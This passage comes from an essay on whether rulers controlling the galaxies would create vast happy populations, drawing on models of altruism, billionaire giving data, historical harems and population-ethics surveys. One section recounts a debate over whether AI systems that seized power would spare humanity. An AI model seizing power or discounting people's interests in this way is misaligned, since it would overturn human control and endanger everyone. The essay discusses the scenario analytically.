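where w is the weight they put on others. They now stop spending on themselves when 1/c = w/(R − c), and the share they give is

w/(1 + w).

The share the ruler gives does not depend on R. If w is 0.05, the ruler gives 4.8%, whether R is a salary, a fortune or the reachable universe.

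The table compares this with linear concern for others, and with a ruler who also has a slightly stronger linear desire of their own. Wealth is shown in multiples of 1/k, the level at which someone with linear concern starts to give.

| Wealth | Share given with linear concern | Share given with logarithmic concern, w = 0.05 | Share given with linear concern and a stronger linear want |
|---|---|---|---|
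| 1 | 0% | 4.8% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 4.8% | 0% |
| 100 | 99% | 4.8% | 0% |
| 1 million | 99.9999% | 4.8% | 0% |

Concern for others might be logarithmic because some people follow a rule, such as giving a tenth of their income, and then feel they have done their part. A ruler might also care only about people who already exist, and those people can run out of uses for resources too. Suppose there are 8 billion of them, each with logarithmic wants, and the ruler cares about each one a billionth as much as about themselves. The combined weight w is then 8, so the ruler gives away eight ninths of everything. That is very generous, but the share doesn't rise with wealth, and the ruler has no reason to create more people.

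Rulers who care about others would value each additional galaxy as much as the last, even after billions of them, only if there were always someone new to benefit. The optimistic argument therefore depends largely on rulers caring about strangers who don't exist yet, and few people show much sign of doing so.

New technology could also keep the share from rising, by giving rulers more ways to spend on themselves. In 1990, no amount of money could buy a smartphone. If the ruler's own satisfaction is a × ln(c), they stop spending on themselves at a/k instead of 1/k. If inventions raised a as fast as R grew, the ruler would always keep the same share. Forethought expects technology to widen the scope for selfish spending. But for this to matter across 10²¹ stars, new luxuries would have to raise a by a factor of nearly 10²¹, which seems very unlikely for food, housing and entertainment.

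### A linear want of one's own

Suppose that a ruler also has a linear want for themselves, perhaps for shrines, and spends x on it while giving y to others:

U = ln(c) + s·x + k·y, where c + x + y = R.

Each extra unit spent on shrines is always worth s to the ruler, and each extra unit given away is always worth k. If s is even 1% larger than k, the ruler gives away nothing, no matter how rich they become. If k is larger, they build no shrines and give away everything beyond a small personal budget. Forethought concludes more generally that most resources will go to whichever preferences level off most slowly. Those preferences might be ideological rather than altruistic, such as a wish to spread a religion.

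The size of k depends partly on how much a unit of resources can do for others. On Bostrom's figures, one star could support about 10³⁸ digital lives. A ruler who values each extra life equally would turn a star into a shrine only if they wanted the shrine more than 10³⁸ happy lives. Such a ruler could care extremely little about each life and still choose the lives. This reasoning doesn't apply to a ruler who places no value on extra lives or thinks digital minds feel nothing.

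### Which selfish wants could use up galaxies

Forethought gives several examples of selfish wants that could be linear and points out that such wants are coherent. This does not show that many people have them.

**Longer life.** A star that could support 10³⁸ digital lives of a century each could instead give a single digital mind 10⁴⁰ years of experience. Even a ruler who wanted 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 would need a second star only if they still cared about the years after that. Most people care less about the distant future than about the near future. Even if each year mattered only a millionth less than the year before, an endless life would be worth no more than a million years at full value.

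A ruler who feared running out of energy might hoard galaxies as fuel, which would keep them empty. But most of the galaxies are too far away for anything sent back to reach Earth, so they would be useless to a ruler who stayed there, however long that ruler hoped to live.

**Copies of oneself.** A ruler might want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. The copies could live wherever the resources are, so distance would not be an obstacle. This future would be strange but perhaps not bad. On the total view, 10⁵⁸ happy lives are enormously valuable even if the same person lives them all, though it is disputed whether exact duplicates add value.

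Nobody has had the chance to copy themselves, so it is hard to know how many people would want to make many copies. Someone who regards a copy as themselves might be satisfied with a few spares in case of accidents, but someone who regards it as another person has no selfish reason to make it. The closest familiar wish is for children, but a child is a new person rather than a copy of the parent.

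Forethought suggests that some people might want to own galaxies as collector's items. Collectors are common, but many of them want a complete set, like the essay's imaginary multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. Such a collector may value the last coin more than the first, but after that has nothing left to buy. Rulers with no rivals could complete their set by declaring that they owned every galaxy.

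Owning a galaxy doesn't use it up, either. A ruler could satisfy a limitless desire to own galaxies and still let others live in them, as a landlord still owns a building full of tenants. Whether anyone lived there would depend on the ruler's other motives, unless the ruler wanted the galaxies left untouched.

Rulers have built enormous monuments to themselves for thousands of years, usually with an audience in mind, such as subjects, rivals or gods. Forethought imagines a person who wants more and more shrines to their own image while knowing that the shrines benefit nobody. It is hard to believe that many people would value a billion unvisited shrines twice as much as half a billion. A ruler who built them for a god might, though, because they would think the god was watching.

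**Rivalry.** The desire to outrank other people is common and has no obvious limit. A sole ruler would have nobody to outrank, but a small group might compete. Suppose each of two rulers gains r for every unit by which their art installations exceed the other's. Another unit of art always adds r, so if r is larger than k, each ruler spends everything beyond their personal budget on art, and neither gets ahead if they started with equal resources.

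Rivalry needn't use so many resources, however. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, suggested in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum that people would compete for things that use little computation, such as fancy land on Earth or the coolest-looking stars. Prices might be very high, but a high price doesn't use up resources, since the seller receives whatever the buyer pays. Greenblatt accepts that fashion "could go either way". Rulers might use everything if they compare the sizes of their monuments, but if they compare the sizes of their empires, they will claim galaxies and need not use them.

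Of these wants, rivalry seems the most likely to be linear in practice, and it requires at least two rulers. The others seem rare in a form that would consume galaxies. People with roughly linear preferences, who want something in proportion to the number of galaxies, may be unusual. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists are about ten times as common among them as among people in general. If one in a hundred people were altruists, then about a tenth of those who cared about using the galaxies would be.

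### What the richest people give away

Billionaires give away a small share of what their wealth could earn. Forethought estimates that they had about $16 trillion in total, which at a real return of 5% would yield $800 billion a year without shrinking. They gave about $50 billion a year to charity, or roughly 6% of that income. Forethought also finds very little correlation between how rich people are and what share they give, and notes that in rich countries the correlation may even be negative. It takes this as weak evidence that far greater wealth would not make people much more generous.

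If giving has stayed at $50 billion, newer wealth figures put the share at between 5% and 7%. Forbes counted 3,428 billionaires with $20.1 trillion, according to City AM's *Forbes 40th Annual World's Billionaires List* (2026). A 5% return on that is about $1 trillion, and $50 billion would be 5% of that return. *Billionaire Census 2026* (2026), from Altrata, a firm that tracks wealthy people, found 3,795 billionaires with only $15.1 trillion in 2025, which would make the share 6.6%. These estimates differ only because their wealth totals differ, so a small change in the share is little evidence of a change in generosity.

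Among the richest Americans, giving seems not to have kept up with wealth. A Forbes survey reprinted by Graphic Online found that the 400 richest had $6.6 trillion and had given away $319 billion over their lifetimes. In a year, their wealth had grown by $1.2 trillion and their total giving by $32 billion, less than 3% of the gain. Lifetime giving had fallen from 5% of their wealth to 4.6%. Even among the 25 biggest American donors, lifetime giving had fallen to 14% of wealth by the end of 2025, the lowest share since 2021, according to The Business Standard's *America's most generous givers*. Rising share prices explain some of this, since a fortune can double before its owner decides what to do with it.

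The very richest people, who are the nearest equivalent to future rulers, mostly give even less. ProPakistani's *Many US Wealthiest Billionaires Are Also World’s Least Charitable to the Public* (2026) reproduces Forbes's estimates that Elon Musk had given away 0.06% of his fortune, Larry Page 0.03% and Jeff Bezos 1.85%. Warren Buffett had given 31.87%, but the other nine of the ten richest had together given $27.5 billion, or about 1.1% of what they would have had if they had kept everything. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, World's Richest Man, Has Donated Just 0.06% of His Fortune* reports that 17 of the top 25 donors had given more than 10%, but that Buffett was the only one of the 12 richest Americans to do so.

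This comparison is a little unfair, because people who give away large sums drop down the list of the richest. MacKenzie Scott, who received a large stake in Amazon when she divorced Bezos, has given away 46% of her net worth, according to Fortune (2026). Independent Tribune's *TOP 50 DONORS* notes that only 19 of the 50 biggest American donors of 2025 were also among the 400 richest. But the same selection might apply to rulers, because those who gave away their power early would no longer be in charge when someone decided what to do with the galaxies.

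Greenblatt is more optimistic. He says that the richest people devote large fractions of their wealth to what they claim is altruism, and he guesses that these fractions will grow. Billionaires' pledges support his view better than their actual gifts do. VanderMey (2011) describes the Giving Pledge, a campaign by Buffett and Bill and Melinda Gates that asks billionaires to promise at least half their wealth to charity. Anthropic's co-founders have since pledged to increase their giving, and InvestmentNews' *Wealthy donors stay the course on giving* describes a new group of AI billionaires who seem willing to give away a large share of their fortunes.

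Someone with experience of charitable pledges told Fortune (2026) that donors keep them most of the time. A bigger problem is that the Giving Pledge lets donors wait until they die to give. A donor who does this gives up no comfort, because they can no longer spend the money. A ruler who expected to live for millions of years could sign the same pledge and put off paying for that long.

Charities also compete with heirs. *There are fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide* (Gioino 2026) reports that Altrata expects billionaires to pass $6.6 trillion to spouses and children over the next ten years. Roughly 5,000 people would share it, receiving over a billion dollars each on average. At $50 billion a year, charities would receive $500 billion from living billionaires over the same period, less than a thirteenth as much. But a ruler with many galaxies would need few of them to provide for a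 handful of relatives, even generously.

None of this fits the linear model very well, because that model implies that people give nothing until they reach some level of wealth and then give away nearly everything above it. Buffett and Scott may be examples, but many of the very rich give a few percent or less, which looks more like logarithmic concern with a small w. The linear model could still be right about some of them if they haven't yet reached that level. Forbes put Musk's fortune at $839 billion, which is tiny compared with the output of a star, so a person could be too selfish to give away a trillion dollars and still give away nearly every galaxy they controlled.

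Billionaires don't spend most of what they keep on themselves, either. Musk's fortune grew by about half a trillion dollars in a year, largely because Tesla and SpaceX rose in value, and no one could consume that much. If he holds on to it, he must want control of the companies, a higher rank, or more time to decide. At this level of wealth, luxury probably isn't the main alternative to giving, and it would matter even less to someone who owned galaxies.

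### A moon for everyone

The blogger Scott Alexander makes a cheerful version of the optimistic argument in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He addresses well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear that a few oligarchs will own everything after advanced AI arrives, leaving everyone else in a permanent underclass. He thinks this is unlikely and would be fine even if it happened. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to people less fortunate, so Alexander tells his readers that in the worst case they will each own a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

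The arithmetic supports him. A tenth of 20 billion galaxies is 2 billion, or a quarter of a galaxy (about 25 billion stars) for each of the 8 billion people now alive. Giving each person a moon would take far less. Even if every moon took up a whole star system, 8 billion of them would fit into 8% of a galaxy with 100 billion stars, which is 4 trillionths of the reachable stars. An oligarch who gave away only 0.03% of their wealth, as Page has, could provide these moons tens of millions of times over.

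This argument relies on the oligarch wanting to help. Amodei's pledge is not evidence about anyone else who might end up in charge, and nobody could enforce it against a person who controlled the world. But the amount needed is so small that a very slight concern for other people, or a wish to be popular, might be enough. The argument is a fairly good reason for people alive today not to worry about poverty under a few rulers.

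It gives us much less reason to expect a universe full of people. Giving each of eight billion people a moon would not add any people. Even if they filled each moon with a billion inhabitants for a billion years, as Bostrom imagines for habitable planets, there would be about 8 × 10²⁵ lives, or roughly a billionth of his estimate for biological humans across the reachable universe. On the total view, this would be a somewhat larger version of the small-court future.

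The result would be different if the oligarch gave away the full tenth. Each of 8 billion people would then own 25 billion stars, and they would presumably want different things. If one in a thousand filled their share with happy digital minds, they would create about 10⁵⁴ lives on Bostrom's figures. That is a ten-thousandth of the possible total, but far more than any court would contain. So a ruler who wanted only to be kind to existing people could bring about huge numbers of new lives, provided that they gave away whole galaxies and let the new owners do as they liked.

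### Whether caring slightly means giving slightly

Alexander assumes that a ruler who cares a little about others will give them a little. People have debated this assumption online when discussing whether AI systems that seized power would spare humanity, and the disagreement applies to human rulers too. Optimists say that keeping humanity alive would take perhaps a billionth or a trillionth of the available resources, so an AI system would need to care about us only very slightly to spare us.

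Critics reply that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a small share of one's resources on it. One of them describes a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, sparing the Earth might mean giving up one galaxy of 100 billion stars. That is a tiny fraction of the whole, but someone who found each extra star as useful as the last would compare the Earth with everything they could make from those stars, not with the total they own. If they wanted those other things even slightly more, they would not spare the Earth.

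The optimists answer that people don't usually care about one another in this way. Even someone with fairly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, or wipe out an alien species for its planet when leaving it alone meant giving up so little. People often respect what others want without first checking whether the space could be used for something more valuable. One reply is that we can't assume AI systems would share this habit just because humans do, but that worry has less force when the rulers are human.

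Both sides may be right about different kinds of concern. If a ruler's concern is logarithmic, they will set aside a small share however wealthy they are. If it is linear and competes only with wants that can be fully satisfied, they will give away nearly everything. If it is linear but competes with a stronger linear want, they will give nothing. The strength of the concern could be the same in all three cases.

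Human behaviour mostly looks like the logarithmic case. People follow rules such as giving a tenth, set budgets for different purposes, and spend something even on causes they care about only a little. A ruler who divided up the galaxies the same way would probably spare existing people and make them rich. Respect for what others want wouldn't be enough to bring new people into existence, because people who don't exist don't want anything. The ruler would have to set aside resources specifically for creating people, though even 1% would support a vast population.

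A ruler who sets aside resources for every slight motive will also set some aside for the unpleasant ones. If kindness and revenge each received a billionth of the reachable galaxies, each would get 20 galaxies.

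## Whether evolution gave people a wish for many descendants

A wish for descendants would give a ruler a reason to create new people, which respect for what existing people want does not. Evolution seems a likely source of such a wish, because people who had more surviving children than their neighbours passed on more copies of their genes. If evolution left people wanting as many descendants as possible, a ruler would value the billionth descendant as much as the first and would keep creating more until the galaxies were full.

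Some scientists have come close to saying that people wish for many descendants. *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) quotes Robin Dunbar's suggestion that the variety of social behaviour within a species comes from a single rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity." If so, a despot with a harem and a couple with two children follow the same rule in different circumstances, and a ruler who controlled galaxies would follow it too.

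### Wants that used to lead to children

Tooby and Cosmides reject the idea that evolution gave people a wish for many descendants. Natural selection has no foresight, so it could only favour mechanisms that worked in past environments. Selection tends to raise fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring, but that doesn't mean anyone is trying to raise it. Tooby and Cosmides suspect that people make this mistake because they explain one another's behaviour by goals, so they read a goal into evolution and then assume that every organism shares it.

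In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), Tooby and Cosmides conclude that organisms "are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* gives the example of taste. Human taste evolved when calories were scarce, so people who eat too many calories and too few vitamins still like cheeseburgers. If taste buds tracked fitness directly, these people would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

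The same reasoning applies to the desires for sex and rank, and to love for the children one knows. Before reliable contraception, people who acted on these desires usually had children, so a separate desire for many descendants would have added little.

This difference matters for predicting what people will do. The easiest way to predict a chess program's moves is to assume that it is trying to win, although it only executes instructions. We may be able to predict people in the same way, by assuming that they are trying to have descendants, but such predictions are reliable only in conditions like those in which people's motives evolved. They already fail for a man who pays for a vasectomy, or who never thinks of donating to a sperm bank, although that would be the cheapest way to have dozens of children. A ruler of galaxies would live in conditions even less like those of our ancestors.

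### What despots did with their power

The best evidence for a wish for many descendants comes from powerful men in the past. In *Despotism and Differential Reproduction*, Betzig used reports of how over a hundred societies settled conflicts. She called a society despotic if the person at the top could exploit that position to win conflicts of interest. She also recorded how many wives and concubines the man at the top had.

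Nielsen (2003), in *The Ecological-Evolutionary Typology of Human Societies and the Evolution of Social Inequality*, grouped societies by how they got their food. Among the 83 with data on despotism, none of the hunter-gatherer societies were despotic, compared with 64% of those that farmed and worked metal but had no plough. Among the 77 with data on harems, the man at the top had more than a hundred women in 45.5% of the metalworking societies without ploughs.

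The number of children men had shows a similar trend, though the number women had does not. *Means, variances, and ranges in reproductive success* (Betzig, 2012) reports that the gap between the men with the most and the fewest children reached 15 or 16 children among hunter-gatherers and 80 or 85 among herders and gardeners. Emperors of the first civilisations, from Mesopotamia to Peru, fathered hundreds.

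But more wealth did not always mean a larger harem. Societies with ploughs were generally richer and more stratified than those without, yet only 13% of them were despotic in Nielsen's comparison. In 62%, the man at the top had three wives or fewer. Nielsen warns that the harem data are too sparse for a reliable significance test, but they suggest that custom can limit how many wives a man takes even when he could afford hundreds. Henrich, Boyd and Richerson (2012) note that about 85% of recorded societies let men marry several women, and that men with more status have more wives even among egalitarian foragers.

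Harems are also weak evidence about ordinary men. *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* (Ross et al., 2023) compared 90 human societies with 49 mammal species. It found that men's reproduction was not significantly more equal in societies that impose monogamy than in those that accept polygyny.

The *Guinness Book of Records* credits Moulay Ismail, emperor of Morocco from 1672 to 1727, with 888 children. The psychologist Dorothy Einon argued that he could hardly have had so many, partly because women are fertile for only about an eighth of the time. Oberzaucher and Grammer (2014), in *The Case of Moulay Ismael*, tested the claim with a computer simulation. They relied on Dominique Busnot, a French diplomat who visited in 1704 and reported that the emperor had 600 sons by four wives and 500 concubines. Adding daughters, they estimated that he had 1,171 children in 32 years.

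The simulation gave each woman a random day in her cycle and each sexual encounter a chance of conception. It removed pregnant and nursing women from the pool for 18 months, and it allowed for miscarriages, child deaths and the emperor's ageing. With all the main constraints included, he needed to have sex between 0.83 and 1.63 times a day to father the reported number of children, depending on the model of conception. The lowest figure comes from a model in which rare sex or strong emotion can trigger ovulation. The simulation shows that the reported number is possible, but the only source for that number is one diplomat's account.

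If Busnot was right, Moulay Ismail did not act as though he wanted as many descendants as possible. Midwives suffocated his concubines' daughters at birth, so he lost nearly half his children and any grandchildren those daughters would have had. Concubines had to leave the harem at 30, when they could still have had children. In the simulation, he would have had as many children with 65 to 110 women as with 500. Oberzaucher and Grammer suggest he may have kept the others to deprive rival men of them.

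His harem probably didn't enlarge the population either. On these figures, he had about 2.3 children per woman, or fewer if we count the women who replaced those who left. Most of these women would probably have had more children with husbands. Despots like him fathered a larger share of the next generation without making it larger, so harems are weak evidence that a ruler would fill the galaxies.

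Some rulers had many consorts to secure a single heir. Keith McMahon explains that a Chinese ruler who took a concubine to have a son was doing his sacred duty to continue the line of succession. Rulers needed spare sons because so many children died. *The offspring sex ratio at birth* cites two historians who credit Fath-Ali Shah, a king of Iran, with 260 children, 159 of whom died before him. A ruler who expected to live forever would not need a successor.

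### The lineage linked to Genghis Khan

Genetic evidence seems to show reproduction on a much larger scale. Men inherit the Y chromosome from their fathers almost unchanged, so researchers can use it to trace male-line descent. *The genetic legacy of the Mongols* (Zerjal, Xue and colleagues, 2003) reports one Y-chromosome lineage in 16 populations between the Pacific and the Caspian Sea. Science News' *Genghis Khan's Legacy?* gives the sample as more than 2,100 men. About 8% of men in the region carried the lineage, equivalent to 0.5% of men worldwide. Zerjal and colleagues traced it to Mongolia about 1,000 years ago and proposed that Genghis Khan's male-line descendants had spread it through their behaviour, a process they called social selection.

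Later work has cast doubt on the link to Genghis Khan. *Inferring human history in East Asia from Y chromosomes* reports that the lineage is most common among the Kerey, a tribe in Kazakhstan, and that the 76.5% of Kerey men who carry it are unlikely to have inherited it from him. *Y-Chromosomal insights into the paternal genealogy of the Kerey tribe* treats it as one of the founding lineages of an old Mongol clan, the Niru'un. *Molecular Genealogy of a Mongol Queen's Family* proposes a different lineage for Genghis Khan, based on graves in eastern Mongolia that it attributes to his family.

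In February 2026, a team led by Ayken Askapuli published DNA from tombs of the Golden Horde, the part of the empire that Genghis Khan's eldest son and his descendants ruled. According to UW–Madison's *DNA analysis provides insight into Mongol Empire’s genetics*, the men in the tombs belonged to a branch of the same lineage that is much rarer today than the main branch. Archaeology Magazine's *Who’s Related to Genghis Khan?* (2026) adds that this branch is also less common on the Mongolian plateau. These findings don't settle the question because nobody has found Genghis Khan's body, as Live Science's *Far fewer people are related to Genghis Khan than previously assumed* notes.

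Even if he founded the lineage, we could infer little about what he wanted from its size. In 2003, 0.5% of the world's men was about 16 million. With 30-year generations, one founder would have that many male-line descendants after 1,000 years if each man left an average of about 1.65 sons who had sons. A family could grow this large by staying slightly more prosperous than its neighbours for long enough, even if no one in it wanted 16 million descendants.

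### Smaller families in richer societies

Families have shrunk as societies have become richer, whereas they should have grown if people wanted as many descendants as they could support. Women worldwide had about five children each in the 1960s and have a little over two today. In the United States, the average fell below four in the late 19th century. Forethought estimates that if it had stayed at four or more, the country would now have over a billion people.

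In some countries, including Sweden, men with high incomes have more children than men with low incomes, mostly because they are less likely to remain childless. But even these high-income men have only about two children on average, far fewer than they could afford.

Some very rich people are exceptions. Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, reportedly has a hundred or more children, most of them through sperm donation. This is only one case, and a man may donate sperm to help infertile couples without caring how many descendants he has. Any billionaire could pay surrogate mothers and nannies to bear and raise hundreds of children, but very few are known to have done so. Still, if even one person who wanted many descendants became the ruler, that would be enough for the wish to shape the future.

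### Children without the old limits

Perhaps people have small families only because children take so much time, money and effort. Artificial wombs would make pregnancy unnecessary, and cloning would let a ruler have children without a partner. Copied minds would not need bodies or childhoods. Nobody has yet produced a person in any of these ways, but a ruler with superintelligent AI might be able to use all of them.

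A ruler could not fill the galaxies with only their own children. A child every second for a billion years would come to about 3 × 10¹⁶ children, a tiny fraction of the 10³⁵ biological lives in Bostrom's estimate. But if the number of descendants doubled each generation, a single generation would reach 10³⁵ after about 116 doublings, given enough room. So the ruler would have to want their descendants to keep multiplying, or at least allow it.

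The desires that used to lead to children don't obviously favour having vast numbers of descendants. Better technology would separate sex from reproduction even more completely than contraception has. Loving children as individuals takes time with each of them. A parent who lived for a million years and did nothing else could spend a thousand years with each of a thousand children, but only about 30 seconds with each of a trillion. Parental love is also mostly a wish for one's existing children to do well. Parents who adore their two children don't usually think that having four would be twice as good, let alone that they should have a trillion.

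A digital child with a face, a voice and a need for comfort could well arouse the same parental love as a baby. Tooby and Cosmides argue that our emotions sort new situations into kinds that recurred in the evolutionary past, so each person "meets the present only as a version of the past." A register of a trillion names probably would not arouse the same feelings, so a ruler might want a large family, but one small enough to know.

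Feelings for kin also tend to fade with distance. Suppose that a ruler valued descendants in proportion to the share of genes inherited from the ruler, and that each descendant had k children with unrelated partners. The nth generation would have kⁿ members, each with an average share of 1/2ⁿ, so the ruler would give that generation a total weight of

kⁿ × (1/2)ⁿ = (k/2)ⁿ.

If each descendant has two children, every generation has the same total weight. If each has four, the total doubles each generation, so this ruler would have a strong reason to found a fertile dynasty. But a clone inherits all the ruler's genes, so it would count as much as 1,024 tenth-generation descendants.

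A ruler who really wanted to spread their genes wouldn't need people, because freezers full of DNA would hold far more copies per ton than living bodies. Digital minds have no genes, so they would be worthless to such a ruler. So on the total view, we shouldn't hope for a ruler who sincerely tries to maximise genetic fitness.

Culture may be a more likely source of a wish for vast numbers of descendants. In Genesis, God promises Abraham descendants as numerous as the stars. A ruler who adopted this as a personal ambition would want at least 10²¹ descendants, and would have a reason to let them live throughout the reachable universe. Some families and religions do prize many children for their own sake, so a ruler could have this wish. But it would depend on the ruler's beliefs, and we can't infer it from the fact that humans evolved.

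### Whether the wish would cover the heirs' welfare

A ruler could want many heirs without caring how they lived. Moulay Ismail's reported treatment of his infant daughters is an extreme case. Henrich and colleagues argue that when societies require monogamy, members of a household are more closely related and quarrel less, which reduces child neglect, abuse and homicide. They also argue that men then put less effort into finding wives and more into caring for children. This suggests that a father with many families has less care to give each child.

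A ruler who controlled galaxies would have plenty of food, medicine and tutors, and machines could bring up a billion heirs in comfort even if the ruler never met them. Scarcity would therefore be a much smaller danger than it was in a royal harem, and even slight affection from the ruler might be enough to give the heirs good lives. The greater danger would be a ruler who wanted heirs only as proof of importance, or who came to see them as rivals for power.

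Parental feeling could thus make a ruler's family happy while leaving the galaxies empty. Even a thousand heirs with excellent lives would be only a small court. A trillion heirs would also amount to a small court if they never had children, because more people, 10¹³ in total, would live in a court of a million over a billion years.

### Whether patient or fertile lineages would take over

Evolution might lead people to fill the galaxies even if hardly anyone now wants many descendants, because those who do will tend to leave more. If one couple in a million has three surviving children and passes on a preference for larger families, while other couples have two, the first group grows by half each generation. After 34 generations, or about a thousand years, it makes up almost half the population.

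Patience could spread in a similar way. People who spend all their income stay about as rich, while a fortune that grows by 1% a year becomes about 21,000 times as large in a thousand years. Forethought suggests that this might favour altruists, since people who care impartially about others have a reason to save and help more people later. They might also choose to have more children. Over a long time, free choices about saving and family size could leave most wealth with people who care about strangers.

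But patient people aren't necessarily kind. Forethought notes that a selfish person who cares as much about the distant future as about tomorrow would also save, as would a patient believer in a misguided ideology. Such people could come to own the galaxies without caring about anyone else's happiness.

A worse problem is that selection for fertility might fill the galaxies with people whose lives are barely worth living, or worse. If a civilisation expands at a constant speed, the space it occupies grows with the cube of time. A population that grows by a fixed percentage each generation will eventually outgrow that space, so resources per person must fall. Families who stop having children to protect their standard of living then make up a shrinking share of the population, because other families carry on. Forethought lists a future that evolutionary forces shape and nobody chose among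 the ways civilisation could miss a very good outcome.

A few undying rulers could stop this process. Selection works only if some lineages reproduce faster than others, pass on the traits responsible and gain ground as a result. Undying rulers would never hand over power to heirs with different values. If they also controlled all the resources, their subjects' fertility wouldn't matter much, because even a family that had ten children per couple for centuries would own only what the rulers allowed. The rulers could also forbid large families or bar anyone from leaving the solar system.

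Forethought points out that early decisions could leave too little time for selection to work. If a few people took control within 60 years, selection would have had about two generations to act. A group that started at one in a million and grew by half each generation would by then be only about two in a million.

Selection might continue if several rulers shared power and competed, because the one who spent least and invested most would slowly outgrow the others. But if they permanently divided the galaxies by treaty, investing more would not increase anyone's share.

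Rulers who wanted to leave the galaxies idle would also have to stop everyone else from settling them, for as long as anyone might escape. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a self-copying probe might weigh only 30 grams, so a single group of dissidents who escaped with one could start settling galaxies. Digital minds would be even harder to contain, since with enough hardware, one mind whose copies doubled every day would become over a trillion in 40 days. If the rulers failed, the galaxies would go to whichever settlers spread fastest, however happy or miserable they were.

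## Whether people want to create happy strangers or digital minds

A ruler who doesn't want descendants might still fill the galaxies with people because they think it is good for happy people to exist, whether or not those people are related to them.

Four attitudes are easy to confuse: wanting to help people who already exist, wanting humanity to continue, thinking the world is better if it contains extra happy people, and being willing to give something up to create them. A ruler with billions of idle galaxies would have little to give up, so merely thinking that extra happy people are good might be enough for them to create many. Wanting to help existing people or keep humanity going would not be enough.

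### Wanting humanity to continue

Most people want humanity to continue. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) found that 78% of 183 Americans said human extinction would be bad. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of 185 Americans and 70% of 143 people in China thought it would be bad if humans went extinct in the next hundred years. Most of the others thought it would be neither good nor bad.

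But people seem to think mainly of the victims. Schubert and colleagues asked participants to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. The step from the first outcome to the second adds four times as many deaths as the step from the second to the third, but only the latter eliminates future generations, since humanity could recover from losing 80%. Among participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst, only 23% in Britain and 19% in America thought the step to extinction was the greater loss.

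The answers changed when the psychologists told people that survivors would have a very long future, better than today in every conceivable way. Now 77% of the British and 67% of the American participants thought the step to extinction was bigger. Many people, then, do value a good future once someone describes it to them. But the description stressed how long and happy the future would be rather than how many people would live in it.

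Coleman and colleagues also asked why extinction would be bad. The most popular reasons were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. A ruler's court of a million people could preserve human progress and raise future generations indefinitely, so a ruler who dreaded extinction could still be content to leave galaxies unused.

### Whether extra happy people make the world better

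Caviola, Althaus and colleagues asked about extra people more directly in *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), which reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In one, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad. They rated how much better or worse the world would be if one extremely happy person were added. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good, the average answer was 5.06. For an extremely unhappy person it was 3.08, about as far below the midpoint as the other answer was above it.

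Another experiment with 369 participants compared an empty world with one that already held 10 billion neutral people. Adding a happy person scored 5.64 in the empty world and 4.74 in the populated one. Fewer than 2% of participants said that the question made no sense or that they didn't know.

These results count against the idea that most people share Narveson's neutrality about making happy people. Caviola and colleagues also describe a study by the economist Dean Spears, who asked about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% of his participants thought the child's possible happiness and possible suffering were both relevant, while 15% thought only the possible suffering was.

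But people are only modestly enthusiastic about creating extra happy people, and their answers depend on the question. When Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 out of 7, close to the midpoint. The wording may partly explain why their result differs from Caviola's. They asked about an ordinary happy person, whereas Caviola's participants had just read about a scale that ran up to the best bliss imaginable.

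Reinstein summarised two reviews of Caviola's paper for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, and called the paper a strong start that needs follow-up. One reviewer was only weakly confident that people reject neutrality, because people's answers might change with the set of populations they were shown. That worry seems reasonable, since the paper's later experiments gave less encouraging results.

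### How large a happy population people want

Caviola and colleagues asked 789 Americans to choose between pairs of civilisations that would last for millions of years and differ only in size, with one ten times as large as the other. About half read that everyone in both civilisations was happy, and the rest that everyone was unhappy. The table shows the average answers, and those above 4 favour the larger civilisation.

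| Sizes compared | Everyone happy | Everyone unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 10,000 | 5.12 | 3.04 |
| 1 million and 10 million | 4.33 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion and 10 billion | 3.71 | 2.32 |

As the numbers grew, participants became less keen on adding happy people and more opposed to adding unhappy ones. They slightly preferred a billion happy people to ten billion. When the psychologists asked for the ideal size of a happy civilisation, the median answer was 1.5 million people.

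That is roughly the size of the court that would leave the galaxies unused. On the total view, it is a terrible answer. A ruler who agreed with it could keep the population tiny without being selfish or cruel, because they would think they had built the ideal society.

We should be careful with this number because the instructions left open whether other people lived elsewhere, so some participants may have pictured one pleasant country among many. Participants had read that the civilisation would have several Earth-like planets and no problems with resources or overpopulation, but several still mentioned crowding in their comments. A ruler might worry less about crowding if the new people lived in another galaxy. The preference for one billion over ten billion was also weak, and participants disagreed widely.

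People also care about how well each person lives. Participants preferred 100,000 people at happiness level 90 to 1,000 people at level 100, so they would accept a small loss in happiness for a large gain in numbers. But they preferred 1,000 people at level 100 to a billion at level 50. In another experiment, they tended to oppose adding 1,000 people at level 10 to a population of 1,000 at level 100, even though the new people's lives were worth living and the two groups would never meet.

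Even if a ruler of galaxies could avoid this objection by giving everyone an excellent life, many people would see no point in creating more people. When Spears asked people to rank populations of "10 billion" and "many more", only 46% thought the larger population was better if everyone's life was excellent, and 35% if the lives were merely good. He didn't specify how many more, and some participants were probably thinking of an overcrowded Earth.

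### From approving to acting

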